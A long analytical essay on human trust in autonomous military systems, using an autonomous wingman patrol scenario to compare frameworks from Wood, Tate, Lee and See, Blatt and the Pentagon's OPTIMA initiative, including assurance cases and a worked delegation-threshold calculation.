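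The two kinds of trust are also less distinct than they seem, because predictability can apply to the limits of behaviour as well as to each move. The pilot doesn't need to predict the wingman's exact track. If she knew that it would never leave a gap of more than five kilometres for more than a minute, whatever the enemy did, she might be able to ignore how it chose its route. Roff and Danks's argument therefore has most force where nobody can establish such limits, or where the limits are so wide that the infantry could die even if the wingman stayed within them.

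*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on autonomous weapons, describes trust as binary. If people view the weapons as tools, reliability and predictability suffice, but if they view them as moral agents, the threshold for trust is higher. This seems to put too much weight on which label people use. A pilot who regards an autonomous wingman as a tool still needs to know whether it will cover its assigned area or stay safe when it can't do both.

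### Performance trust and moral trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied the words people use for trust. They found in 2021, according to Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), that "Can I trust this person?" can mean asking whether the person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. They group reliable and capable under performance trust, and sincere and ethical under moral trust. People tend to judge machines by performance, and usually judge one another by both performance and morality.

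Wood argues that military users have reason to ask moral questions about machines too. He imagines a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of nearby civilians. Another system strikes less often because its designers built in restraint. The second system is less reliable if reliability means hitting targets, but it may be more ethical, and a single trustworthiness score would hide that difference.

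He adds that the answer depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy because it is no use for their work, while a regular unit fighting a similar enemy might trust the same drone because it kills reliably.

McKnight and colleagues' three beliefs don't easily capture restraint. It could count as a feature, and so as part of functionality, but a user who asks only whether the product does what she needs may not think to ask what it does to other people. For the patrol, the pilot would want to know whether the software stays out of the helicopters' corridor even when a shortcut through it would improve coverage.

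Wood admits that calling software ethical is still awkward. He thinks that even an opaque system, one whose workings people can't follow, could earn the description if it consistently held back when a target was unclear. But one could equally say that its designers were ethical and that the software does what they intended. Sincerity is even harder to attribute to software. A lieutenant who reports that the north is covered may be lying or telling the truth. Software can also send a false report, but Wood doubts that an AI system could be sincere at all.

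### The handler proposal

If the wingman is neither a colleague nor an ordinary piece of equipment, it may help to compare it with something else soldiers already depend on. Wood rejects the comparison some writers make between autonomous weapons and child soldiers, because children are too unpredictable and using them in war is plainly wrong. Others compare a human and a machine working together to a centaur, half man and half horse, but this hides the fact that the machine may do something its human partner didn't intend.

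Wood proposes the military dog as a comparison. A dog can learn complex tasks and perform them reliably, but it may misbehave for reasons its handler can't see. Its training also shapes how it carries out an order. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch on command, but the hunting dog will bolt after the object, while the guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe.

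Wood concludes that people should see themselves as handlers of autonomous systems rather than users. A good handler's trust comes mainly from familiarity. Owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood grants that familiarity alone may not make an owner good at predicting a dog's behavior, and that some technical knowledge is needed too.

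The proposal would change the pilot's work at several stages:

- During the software's training, she would learn what data it uses and what mistakes it makes, and would deliberately try to trick it into failing.
- On a mission, she would decide whether conditions were suitable for letting it act, and would be responsible for the result. If an officer ordered a strike that she judged too dangerous to civilians, she would have to halt it.
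- Afterwards, she would help technicians find the cause of any failure and have a say in how they retrained the system.

This is a practical answer to Roff and Danks, who complained that soldiers have no good way to get to know these systems. A pilot who has watched the software fail repeatedly in training would plausibly know better when to check on it. But Wood argues for this without testing it, and he leaves the details to later work with military professionals.

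He also discusses the limits of the comparison. A frightened dog's mistake is probably limited to that dog and that moment. An AI system's mistake may come from bad training data or a programming error, and a network can spread it to many aircraft at once. The cues a dog handler learns to watch for, such as fear, also won't help against an enemy who is jamming or deceiving the software.

Frequent updates are another problem, because the pilot's feel for last month's version could mislead her about this month's. An update can change the software's behavior overnight, whereas a dog's habits change gradually. Handlers would have to relearn the software after each significant update, which would either delay updates or leave handlers using software they hadn't yet relearned.

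Wood's account of responsibility also needs a limit, because a clear line of responsibility is useful only if it leads to someone who could have prevented the failure. It seems fair to blame a handler who sends the wingman over the valley in conditions she knows confuse it. But if an enemy has poisoned the training data and nobody could have warned her, the blame belongs elsewhere.

### Partners or tools?

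Wood says that handlers should treat the systems carefully and also view them as teammates, whether or not the systems really are agents. Many people in defence would like the same thing. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the US military's hope of using intelligent machines as partners to human operators as well as tools.

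An uncrewed jet can fly ahead of a crewed one and take risks that a commander wouldn't ask a person to take. In *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), Michael Mayer of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (not the Mayer of the 1995 model) writes that future systems could make their own decisions as a battle changes. He argues that armed forces will gain the full benefit only if people are comfortable relying on AI "not just as a tool, but as a member of the team".

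Konaev and colleagues conceded in 2021 that autonomous systems were still largely tools and often failed in unfamiliar situations. Uncrewed jets have since carried out broad instructions from F-22 pilots in tests. This is progress towards a machine that can do a wingman's job, but a machine could do that whole job without any loyalty to the pilot.

Konaev and colleagues define trust as a human's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks. This definition suits a tool quite well, since it describes performance trust and leaves out sincerity and goodwill. But they also want to know how soldiers could come to trust AI partners as they now trust fellow soldiers. Soldiers expect one another to care whether they live, and their trust is usually mutual. Better reliability alone would not provide that care or make the trust mutual.

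Wood argues for treating an unpredictable system as a partner because treating it like a hammer would be risky, perhaps negligent. He is right about the risk, but that doesn't make the system a teammate. Bomb-disposal engineers take great care with unexploded bombs without regarding them as partners. Handlers' main task is to judge the system accurately, so it is also odd to ask them to adopt a view of it regardless of whether that view is true.

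The attitude could also get people killed. Wood repeats a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Armed forces buy such machines partly so that soldiers won't have to take those risks. Wood proposes that handlers bond with the software instead, since it survives when the aircraft is lost. This might stop a pilot from risking her life for an airframe, but it could also make her slower to report that the software has become unsafe.

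For the patrol, it seems better to treat the wingman as a tool that makes choices. The pilot should learn its priorities as carefully as she would learn the lieutenant's, and she may well talk to it as if it were a person. But if it leaves the infantry exposed, she should complain to the people who built it, approved it and loaded it into the aircraft.

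## How does trust differ from trustworthiness?

A pilot can trust an autonomous wingman that patrols badly, or distrust one that patrols well, because its trustworthiness does not depend on her opinion of it. Duenser and Douglas point out that users won't necessarily trust a trustworthy system, because trust is an attitude that only they can grant. According to MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), an automated system has a real level of competency whether or not anyone can measure it accurately.

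People have relied on automation both too much and too little, mistakes known as misuse and disuse. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

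### Tate's three conditions

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. If people employ it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. If people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable.
3. The people it is meant to work with dependably employ it correctly.

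A wingman that covered the whole northern box by cutting through the helicopters' corridor would meet the first condition but not the second. It would also fail the third if pilots couldn't tell when to check on it.

Tate illustrates the third condition with a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to act suddenly and decisively after hours of boredom. Such a car can't be trustworthy, however well it drives the rest of the time, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they have no part in. He also cites AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in medical images during controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary clinical practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Pilots might likewise check a wingman's track more carefully on a test range than on their fortieth routine patrol.

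The third condition makes trustworthiness depend partly on how people behave. Suppose the software warns of a gap with a small amber symbol and most pilots miss it. By Tate's definition, the system is untrustworthy even if the software works as designed, because the people it was built for can't dependably use it. This seems right, because a warning doesn't protect the infantry if the pilot misses it. Trustworthiness still differs from trust, since the condition concerns the intended users in general, and one pilot's mistaken opinion of the software doesn't make it less trustworthy.

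### Assurance and the assurance case

Tate compares machine learning to civil engineering in its infancy, when builders could often put up a bridge without being able to work out what load it would carry. An air force may therefore have a trustworthy autonomous wingman but no good grounds for using it.

Tate defines assurance as an approving authority's justified confidence in a system for a specified use. He adds that the level of assurance depends on whose trust is needed, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much confidence the evidence supports. The authority could therefore accept test results for patrols over the sea but reject the same results for patrols over troops.

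The authority's usual tool is an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Safety and cybersecurity engineers already write them routinely. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to an AI-based model of British airspace, divides an assurance case into several kinds of element. A case for the northern patrol might include the following:

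| Element | Example for the patrol |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The software is trustworthy enough to patrol above friendly troops |
| Strategy | Argue separately about coverage, the helicopter corridor and pilots' use of the display |
| Property claim | The software never leaves a gap of more than five kilometres for more than a minute |
| Evidence | Results of flights and simulations in which enemy radars switched on |
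| Assumption | Nobody is jamming the wingman's sensors |
| Justification | The engineers' reasons for choosing five kilometres as the limit |

Writing the argument out this way shows what it depends on. If the enemy starts jamming, the test results in the case may all still be correct, but they no longer support the claim about gaps.

A more recent version of the idea comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, working with MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operating within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. These grounds must hold throughout the system's life. A system is "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case for it.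 Read literally, this would allow a careless board to make a system assured by accepting a bad argument, which Tate rules out by requiring that the confidence be justified.

Kapusta and colleagues pay more attention to what happens after approval. They require operators to monitor the system in service, and they require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unanticipated risk appears. They also treat retraining the software as a modification that needs managing. For the wingman, a new software version or a new enemy jammer could be a reason to reassess the system.

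They also warn against dividing the work among specialists who don't compare results. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable while a security team checks its software for known weaknesses. Both could approve the robot without noticing that false sensor data can make it manoeuvre dangerously. Tate thinks separate reviews are reasonable for toasters and telephones, but not for a self-driving car, whose safety, security and performance depend on one another.

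### Different evidence for different people

Tate criticises a 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz for proposing that testing should "build trust" with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. He argues that the commander needs assurance, but the operator needs to rely on the system when that is appropriate and not otherwise. Appropriate reliance depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as testing.

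In the patrol case, a mission commander deciding whether to count the north as covered would want to know how often such patrols succeed in the conditions expected that day. A 95% success rate would help the commander decide, for instance, how many aircraft to hold in reserve. It would be much less useful to the pilot at minute twelve, because she couldn't tell from it whether this patrol was one of the 5% that fail. She needs a display that shows the gap, and enough practice to recognise the situations where gaps occur.

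The approving authority must consider uses it will never see. In Tate's example, the regulator of a self-driving car needs assurance that the car complies with the relevant laws, regulations and standards. A regulator responsible for public safety may also tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer or the manufacturer would. The manufacturer wants to know that the car will be profitable and that its own legal liability is acceptable. For the wingman, the authority would want evidence about every condition it intends to permit, including ones a particular pilot may never meet.

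The same evidence can persuade one group and be useless to another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. As Tate notes, this was irrelevant to regulators, but the public might well take it into account. A passenger who can't assess the redesigned aircraft may reasonably learn something from seeing well-informed people fly their families on it. Regulators have the engineering data and don't need this indirect evidence.

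### Why nobody can "build in" trust

Tate wrote partly in response to engineers and executives who spoke of "building trust in" to AI. One engineering method, the Trust V, held that developers must build in trust from the start, as they do quality. Tate replies that the method really describes how to make a system trustworthy. A watchmaker can make a watch accurate without consulting anyone, but developers can't produce trust by themselves. They have to find out, often by trial and error with users, customers and the public, how people will use the system and what information will lead each group to trust it appropriately.

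The usual proposal for building trust is transparency, meaning that people can see how the system works or that the system explains its choices. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust alongside principles of AI ethics, and 108 of them discussed it in connection with transparency and explainability. Many assumed that these features build trust. Where the papers had evidence, it was mixed. Explanations made users more willing to trust AI in some cases, but transparency reduced trust in others.

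A fall in trust may also be the right result. If a new display showed pilots that the wingman abandons the western end of its box whenever a radar switches on, they should trust the wingman less over the valley. Tate values explanations more narrowly, for helping operators rely on a system appropriately or giving stakeholders more confidence in a claim about it. An explanation that helps the pilot in the air may not help the authority, and vice versa.

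Tate argues convincingly that no design can guarantee that everyone who needs to trust the system will trust it to the right degree. It would seem too strong to claim that design has no influence on trust, since even the wingman's voice could affect a pilot's trust in it. Tate himself accepts that designers have to deal with some problems between people and machines early, because later changes to training or the interface can't fix them.

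### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that can support an operator's trust into three groups. Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether its current use matches their intent. Lee and See link these groups to ability, integrity and benevolence, the three grounds for trusting a person in the 1995 model.

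The pilot might know that the wingman covered its box on nineteen of its last twenty patrols (performance), that it weighs coverage against danger to the aircraft when it plans a track (process), and that its designers intended it to look for crewed aircraft rather than small drones (purpose). Each fact gives her different information. If the enemy starts sending small drones, for example, the wingman's good record becomes a poor guide to its future performance.

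People also use one kind of information to infer another. After twenty quiet patrols in which no radar switched on, the pilot may infer that the software always puts coverage first, even though it may do so only until a radar threatens the aircraft. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when inferences and observations conflict. They also cite research suggesting that trust with a single basis can be fragile and that having several makes it more robust. A pilot who knew about the trade-off beforehand would have known to look for the eastward move and would be less shocked by it.

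### Calibration, over-trust and under-trust

Calibration is the match between how far someone trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. Over-trust means trusting the system more than its capabilities warrant, which can lead to misuse. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting it less than its capabilities warrant, which can lead to disuse.

A person's trust can be about right overall but wrong in each particular case, so Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability. If jamming cuts the wingman's chance of success from 95% to 70% and the pilot becomes only slightly more cautious, her trust has poor resolution.

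Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular moment. If her trust had high functional specificity, she would trust the wingman's patrolling and its formation flying to different degrees. If it had high temporal specificity, her trust would fall when the jamming began and recover when the jamming stopped.

MITRE recommends that trust in a system not exceed its trustworthiness. This guards against over-trust, but a pilot could comply by never delegating anything, which would leave her alone against a larger force. MITRE also makes a more balanced, practical proposal, which is to expand an autonomous system's authority as confidence in it grows. Aviation regulators do this with twin-engine airliners, letting them fly further from diversion airports as confidence in their engines grows. The wingman might start on an empty range, move on to quiet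 sectors, and patrol over the valley only after doing well in both.

Lee and See describe an experiment in which people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation were better at detecting its failures when its reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a complacency scale, which measures this tendency, detected 53.4% of failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research. A squadron that picked sceptical pilots to supervise its wingmen might therefore not be any safer.

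### How reliable does the wingman have to be?

A pilot whose trust is well calibrated knows how likely the wingman is to succeed, but she still has to decide whether that is likely enough. That decision depends on what she stands to gain and lose, and on her alternatives.

Let p be the probability that the wingman holds the northern box. If it does, the pilot gains G. If it fails, she loses L. If she doesn't delegate, her best alternative is worth A. Delegating is then worth, on average:

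pG − (1 − p)L

It pays when this is at least as much as the alternative:

pG − (1 − p)L ≥ A

Adding L to both sides and collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) ≥ A + L, so the threshold is:

p ≥ (A + L) / (G + L)

Suppose that holding the north while she deals with every contact in the east is worth 10 points. A failure loses 40 points, averaged over the times when an attacker comes through the gap and the times when nobody does. Her best alternative, watching the north herself and dealing with only a few of the eastern contacts, is worth 2 points. The threshold is (2 + 40) / (10 + 40), or 0.84.

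Over an empty test range, she might lose only 5 points if the wingman failed. With the same gain and the same alternative, the threshold would drop to 7/15, or about 0.47. A wingman that succeeds 70% of the time would be good enough for the range but not for the valley. The threshold also falls if her alternative gets worse, and it rises to 1 if the alternative is as good as a successful patrol, because she could then gain nothing by delegating.

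The 1995 model compares trust with perceived risk but gives neither a unit. In this version, the pilot's estimate of p reflects her view of the wingman, and the threshold reflects the stakes. The estimate is a belief, not a willingness to be vulnerable, but a pilot who cares about results would base that willingness on it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people may not notice when they cross such a threshold. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* examined automated help with finding and identifying targets. How reliable the automation had to be to improve performance depended on the task and on which aspect of performance the researchers measured. Task features that strongly affected performance had less effect on people's reported trust. Users may therefore not realize that a system that helped them with one search is making them worse at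 another.

### An invented example with jamming

The following numbers are invented. The wingman's true chance of holding the north is 0.95 in clear conditions and 0.70 under jamming, and the two conditions are equally common. The pilot believes the chance is 0.85 in both. The payoffs are the same as before, so the threshold is 0.84.

| Conditions | True chance of success | Value of delegating | Value of the alternative |
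|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Jamming | 0.70 | −5 | 2 |

Her belief is close to the true average of 0.825, so a researcher who compared only the averages would call her well calibrated. But 0.85 is just above the threshold, so she delegates on every patrol. Under jamming, delegating is worth −5 points, while not delegating would give her 2. Over many patrols, she averages 1.25 points, less than the 2 she would have got by never delegating.

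Correcting her average belief would help only a little. If she learned that the true average was 0.825, her trust would fall below the threshold and she would stop delegating. That would raise her average score to 2 points, but she would lose 5.5 points on every clear patrol. A pilot who delegated in clear conditions and watched the north herself under jamming would average 4.75. To do this, she only needs to trust the wingman less when the enemy is jamming, not change how much she trusts it overall.

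A pilot can also delegate the right proportion of the time but on the wrong patrols. Suppose another pilot leaves the north to the wingman on exactly half of her patrols, but chooses them by how busy she is, which has nothing to do with jamming. She averages 1.625 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies people who receive advice from AI, and separates the loss from following it too often or too rarely (reliance loss) from the loss from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). By analogy, the pilot who always delegates suffers only reliance loss, and the one who goes by her workload suffers only discrimination loss.

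This distinction mattered in an experiment in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with advice from an AI system. The original researchers suspected that participants relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed, rather than correct their overall trust in it. For the pilot, that might mean a clear warning that the wingman's sensors are being jammed.

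An approving authority could use the same result to permit patrols only in clear conditions, where the wingman is well above the threshold. The restriction would work only if pilots could tell when jamming had started, so Tate's third condition would still apply.

### What the threshold leaves out

The formula doesn't specify whose losses count. The 40 points in the example include harm to the infantry. Like the commander who cares only about the inquiry, a pilot who considered only her own safety and career would delegate too readily. If she put the loss at 10, her threshold would fall to 0.6, and she would leave the north to the wingman even under jamming. Better information about the software wouldn't change her mind, so the approving authority might have to forbid the delegation.

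The formula also treats the stakes as independent of the wingman's chance of success. In war, they may not be, since an enemy who is about to attack is more likely to jam the wingman's sensors. A gap would then lose more than 40 points when the wingman was most likely to leave one, and delegating under jamming would be worth less than −5.

Uncertainty about p doesn't appear in the formula either. The pilot's estimate of 0.85 may rest on twenty flights or two thousand. If she has one patrol to fly and cares only about the average result, the number of flights makes no difference, because the value of delegating depends only on her best estimate. It matters if she can learn more first, for instance by watching the wingman for the first few minutes. It matters still more to the approving authority, because if the true figure is 0.75, every squadron that flies the software will make the same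 mistake and the losses won't cancel out.

People may also be slow to revise their beliefs about an AI system. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who believed more strongly in a system's accuracy were more likely to delegate to it, as the formula would predict. But new evidence changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, prescribes. Suppose a pilot believes the wingman succeeds 95% of the time, and several bad patrols under jamming should lower her estimate to 75%. If she moved only half as far, she would stop at 85%, still just above the threshold, and would keep delegating.

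She could also do something between delegating and refusing, such as checking the wingman's track once a minute. This might catch a gap early and reduce the loss, but it would also reduce the gain by taking time away from the eastern contacts. The best amount of checking would depend on how quickly a gap becomes dangerous, which the formula does not include.

Finally, p combines different reasons for failure. The software may misjudge where the enemy is, or it may judge correctly but give more weight to saving the aircraft than the pilot would. She may not need to know which for a familiar kind of patrol, because the wingman's record reflects both, but she does need to know before giving it unfamiliar tasks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people often delegate to others whose values differ from theirs, such as financial advisers who charge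 fees their clients would rather not pay. But being willing to delegate every possible decision requires total trust in the agent's beliefs if the two share the same values, and near-perfect agreement on values if they don't. The pilot can therefore reasonably leave a patrol to software whose priorities differ slightly from hers, but its success on patrols gives her little reason to let it choose targets.

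## Where does the term "operational trust" come from, and what do its sources cover?

In May 2004 Nicole Blatt, a US Air Force major studying at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, presented "operational trust" as a new concept in *Operational Trust* (Blatt, 2004), a student paper for a symposium on command and control. The Pentagon gave the same name to an initiative on autonomous machines in 2022, and researchers on autonomous shipping have used it for something narrower. These sources differ on who is trusting and what they trust, so readers can't assume the term means the same thing in each.

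Blatt wrote about network-centric warfare, the idea that forces fight better when data links give everyone the same picture of the battle. Its advocates hoped for "self-synchronisation", in which junior units see the shared picture, know the commander's purpose and coordinate among themselves. Many small groups could then observe, decide and act in parallel instead of waiting for headquarters to decide.

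*Power to the Edge*, a 2003 book by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, listed trust in the information, subordinates, superiors, peers and equipment among the conditions for this. Blatt thought that people who called for trust tended to assume it would exist, although nobody can order others to trust. She wanted to find out what trust depends on so that designers and trainers could influence it.

The machines in her paper are radios, radars, computers and data links, which carry information while people decide what to do about it. The paper does not cover software that chooses where an aircraft flies.

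### Trust as a bet

For Blatt, trust is a bet that entities you cannot control will act predictably and in a way that favours your cause. Only a person can place that bet. In her example, Alice can trust Bob to drive her to school and Bob can trust his car not to break down, but the car can't trust either of them. The trustee can be almost anything, including a radio, a piece of information, democracy or God. Mayer and colleagues would reject most of that list, since they limit trust to parties with a will of their own.

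The bet must be on something the trustor doesn't completely control, because otherwise the outcome is guaranteed. It must also be on something she wants. Blatt gives the example of her sister, who has never been on time for anything. Blatt can predict that her sister will be late for dinner, and could even put money on it, but she doesn't trust her sister to be late.

Blatt says a trustee who does what the trustor expected has "cooperated" and one who doesn't has "defected", whatever the trustee's reasons. She took these terms from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma. A data link that shows the wrong coordinates has defected, and so has a wingman who runs away. In the patrol case, the frightened lieutenant and the software that protects its aircraft would both count as defectors. That simplification does little harm while the pilot is deciding whether to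 look away. Afterwards, she most needs to know whether to discipline somebody or get the software rewritten, and the terms don't distinguish between those cases.

Operational trust is the trust "required from every person and earned from every entity" to accomplish an endeavour. Commanders and subordinates must trust each other, warfighters must trust their peers, operators must trust their equipment, and everyone must trust the procedures. Blatt's closing slides instead describe it as the "aggregate" trust that a campaign requires. Under the first definition, one can ask whether a pilot trusts her controller enough for today's mission. Applying the aggregate definition would require a way to add her trust in the controller to a soldier's trust in his captain, which Blatt doesn't offer.

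She argues that operational trust is special because the mission requires it. Her example is Alice, who drives to work and depends on the roads, her brakes, the other drivers and the system that taught them the rules. If Alice doesn't trust these, she can stay at home. But if she needs her wages to pay the mortgage, "she has to drive and she has to trust".

The woman has to drive, but it doesn't follow that she has to trust other drivers, because she may set off even if they terrify her. Blatt shows only that reliance is necessary, and an air force can order a pilot to rely on a data link. Trust would make the pilot less reluctant and probably faster to rely on it, which fits Blatt's remark that a mission without trust may be merely inefficient. But if "required trust" includes every case in which people have no choice, it includes many cases in which they would refuse to depend on something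 if they could.

### Thud and the missile site

Blatt illustrates the bet with a fictional F-16 pilot, Thud, who leads a flight of four aircraft. Thud has to destroy a mobile surface-to-air missile site so that the other two aircraft can support Army teams on the ground. His wingman's radar-homing missiles should suppress the site long enough for Thud to get close and bomb it.

Thud first asks whether he has to make a bet. His task matters to many people because a failure could leave the Army teams without air support. He can't find the site alone without risking being shot down, so he needs other people's sensors and analysis. How much he needs each of them depends on his alternatives. If the data link fails, for example, someone can read him the coordinates over the radio, though this is slower. Blatt adds that an alternative is less useful if nobody practises it, so a squadron that has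 stopped rehearsing voice procedures depends more on its data link, even if it still has working radios.

Then he works out the stakes by combining how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. On Blatt's colour-coded matrix, a catastrophic consequence is yellow if failure is highly unlikely and red otherwise, while a minor one is green unless failure is highly likely. Blatt also discusses how severity depends on the kind of failure. If target data fails to arrive, Thud loses time and may run low on fuel. If the data is wrong, he may fly his attack over friendly troops, and wrong data is often deadlier because he may not notice the error. Missing data can be just as dangerous when he doesn't know it is missing, for example if his display shows the missile site but not the special forces team already attacking it.

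In judging likelihood, the pilot has good evidence about some trustees and almost none about others. He has trained with his wingman for months and drunk beer with him in the squadron bar. He has never met the controller who sends him the target, and guesses that most controllers are young airmen with little experience, so he is relying on whoever trained the controller. Blatt expects any new network to fail often until engineers have removed its bugs, so a careful pilot should rate the risk as high until he has some experience of it.

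Last, Thud looks for ways to improve his odds. Blatt gives six:

- keeping a good mental picture of what is happening around him
- checking information during the mission and afterwards
- drawing on past experience with the trustee, or on the trustee's reputation
- having more control over what the trustee does
- sharing an objective with the trustee
- expecting to deal with the trustee again

Blatt says that all of these factors make it easier to trust, but they work in different ways. Thud learns more about his wingman from experience, while a shared objective makes the wingman more likely to do what Thud is counting on. Control does neither, because by Blatt's own definition, the more control Thud has, the less he needs to trust anyone. Similarly, a targeting pod that lets him check the coordinates himself protects him even if his opinion of the data link stays low. An engineer who used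 this list to "increase operational trust" could end up building something that reduces the need for it, which might be the better product.

Blatt recognizes why checking matters so much in a network. Headquarters may combine several sensors and become very sure of a target's position, then send the pilot only the answer. The pilot can't see the evidence, so he can't share that confidence. She calls this blind trust, meaning that he has no choice but to trust and no way to reduce the risk, and she insists that headquarters can't just issue a "Trust Me" card. She also complains that squadrons practise attacking missile sites with one another but rarely train with the controllers they will be linked to in war.

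Only some of the six would help a pilot with an autonomous wingman. She can build up experience of the software and check its track. Sharing an objective with it can only mean that its priorities match hers. The prospect of future dealings would not help, because it works by making the trustee fear reprisal, and software has no such fear. Blatt's example is a customer who tips at his hometown café because the waitress will remember him, but might not bother at a truck stop he will never visit again. The software's supplier might fear reprisal, because the US Air Force plans to let pilots' feedback affect how much it pays the supplier.

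### A near miss in Iraq

Blatt ends with an incident she witnessed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A computer on the network restarted and began transmitting old data about a target that coalition forces had destroyed days earlier. A special forces team was now working in that area. The data passed from machine to machine through an air control squadron, which automatically broadcast it, so a fighter pilot received a hostile target that seemed to come from an authoritative source.

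His display also showed the friendly team at the enemy's position. He thought this made no sense, and he had seen the network go wrong before. He checked by radio, then inspected the target with his own sensors, and didn't attack.

Blatt picked this one anecdote to illustrate her argument, so it can't show how often such things happen. It is still the best evidence in the paper, but it doesn't quite support the idea that operations need more trust. The pilot avoided killing the team because, as Blatt says, he did not trust the new data link very much. A more trusting pilot might have dropped the bomb, so the mission required well-calibrated trust.

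The false target had also gained the air control squadron's reputation as it passed through the network. Blatt concludes that every operator should be able to see where data really came from, both during the mission and in the investigation afterwards. She leaves open whether the pilot, the squadron whose stamp the data carried, or the computers' designers would have been accountable if the pilot had attacked.

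The pilot noticed the contradiction because he was looking at the display. The incident would have been harder to catch if he had delegated the search to software, as the pilot in the patrol case does when she hands over the northern box so that she can stop looking at it.

### OPTIMA and the Purdue summit

In 2022 the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which oversees the Pentagon's research, launched Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA). Jaret Riddick, the office's principal director for autonomy, led the public presentation. According to the National Security Innovation Network, a Pentagon office that works with universities and investors, he described the main goal as delivering "trusted autonomy on the battlefield" in complex and contested environments. David Honey, the deputy under secretary, said that the reliability and functionality of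 autonomous systems would be key to success in future combat.

The kickoff was a two-day summit at Purdue University in Indiana on 28 and 29 June, held to plan several years of research and investment. Purdue ICON's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research and Technology (START)* lists the attendees as 68 academics, 23 people from the Department of Defense, 12 from the venture sector and 15 others. They heard panels on methods and metrics centred on humans, on machines and on integrating the two, and then wrote down more than 2,000 ideas in brainstorming sessions.

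One of the tasks was "defining appropriate notions and baseline attributes for operational trusted autonomy", so the Pentagon had named the initiative before its partners agreed on what the name meant. The published summary gives no definition from the sessions. The choice of participants may also have made a good definition harder to reach. Most of the defence bodies on the guest list are laboratories and research offices. The Air Force and Navy are also listed and may have sent some pilots or sailors, but people who would have to depend on these machines in battle were probably a small minority.

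According to Purdue University's *Purdue ICON hosts Summit on Trusted Autonomy with DoD*, Shreyas Sundaram, an engineer who helped run the summit, argued that it isn't enough for someone to declare trust in a machine, and that "We need to have numbers associated with it". He also wanted people to be able to explain why they trust it. Asking for numbers is reasonable for an approving authority, which has to justify its confidence, but less so for a pilot, whose trust may be well placed even if she can't put a figure on it.

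At the summit, Honey also said that industry had invested more than $97 billion in mobility and autonomy start-ups in 2021, and that OPTIMA would help to focus investment. In September, Riddick publicly discussed the initiative with an official and a consultant. National Security Innovation Network's *NSIN at Defense Tech Week* (2022) quotes him as hoping it would become "not another mandate, but a value proposition". At that stage, OPTIMA was an effort to bring researchers, companies and officials together, and it did not set a standard of trust that systems had to meet.

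The fullest description of what OPTIMA meant by trust is in the slides for *Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA)* (Tschan, O'Brien and Langford, 2021). They present work by a contractor, the Aerospace Corporation, funded by the Pentagon's research office. The slides carry a 2021 copyright notice but quote a newspaper interview from the Purdue summit, so they must date from after June 2022. They describe OPTIMA as exploring trust as a "battlefield asset" that is measurable and auditable, and that provides "bi-directional" characteristics of autonomy in real time. They also quote Riddick as wanting to deliver trust as a product.

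Tate's objection to "building trust in" also applies here. "Bi-directional" departs further from Blatt, who held that only people can trust, because it suggests that the machine also trusts the human. It could mean that the wingman's software estimates how busy the pilot is and whether she is likely to answer a warning. Such an estimate might be very useful, but the software would have nothing to lose by being wrong, so it would not be trusting the pilot if trust is defined as willingness to be vulnerable.

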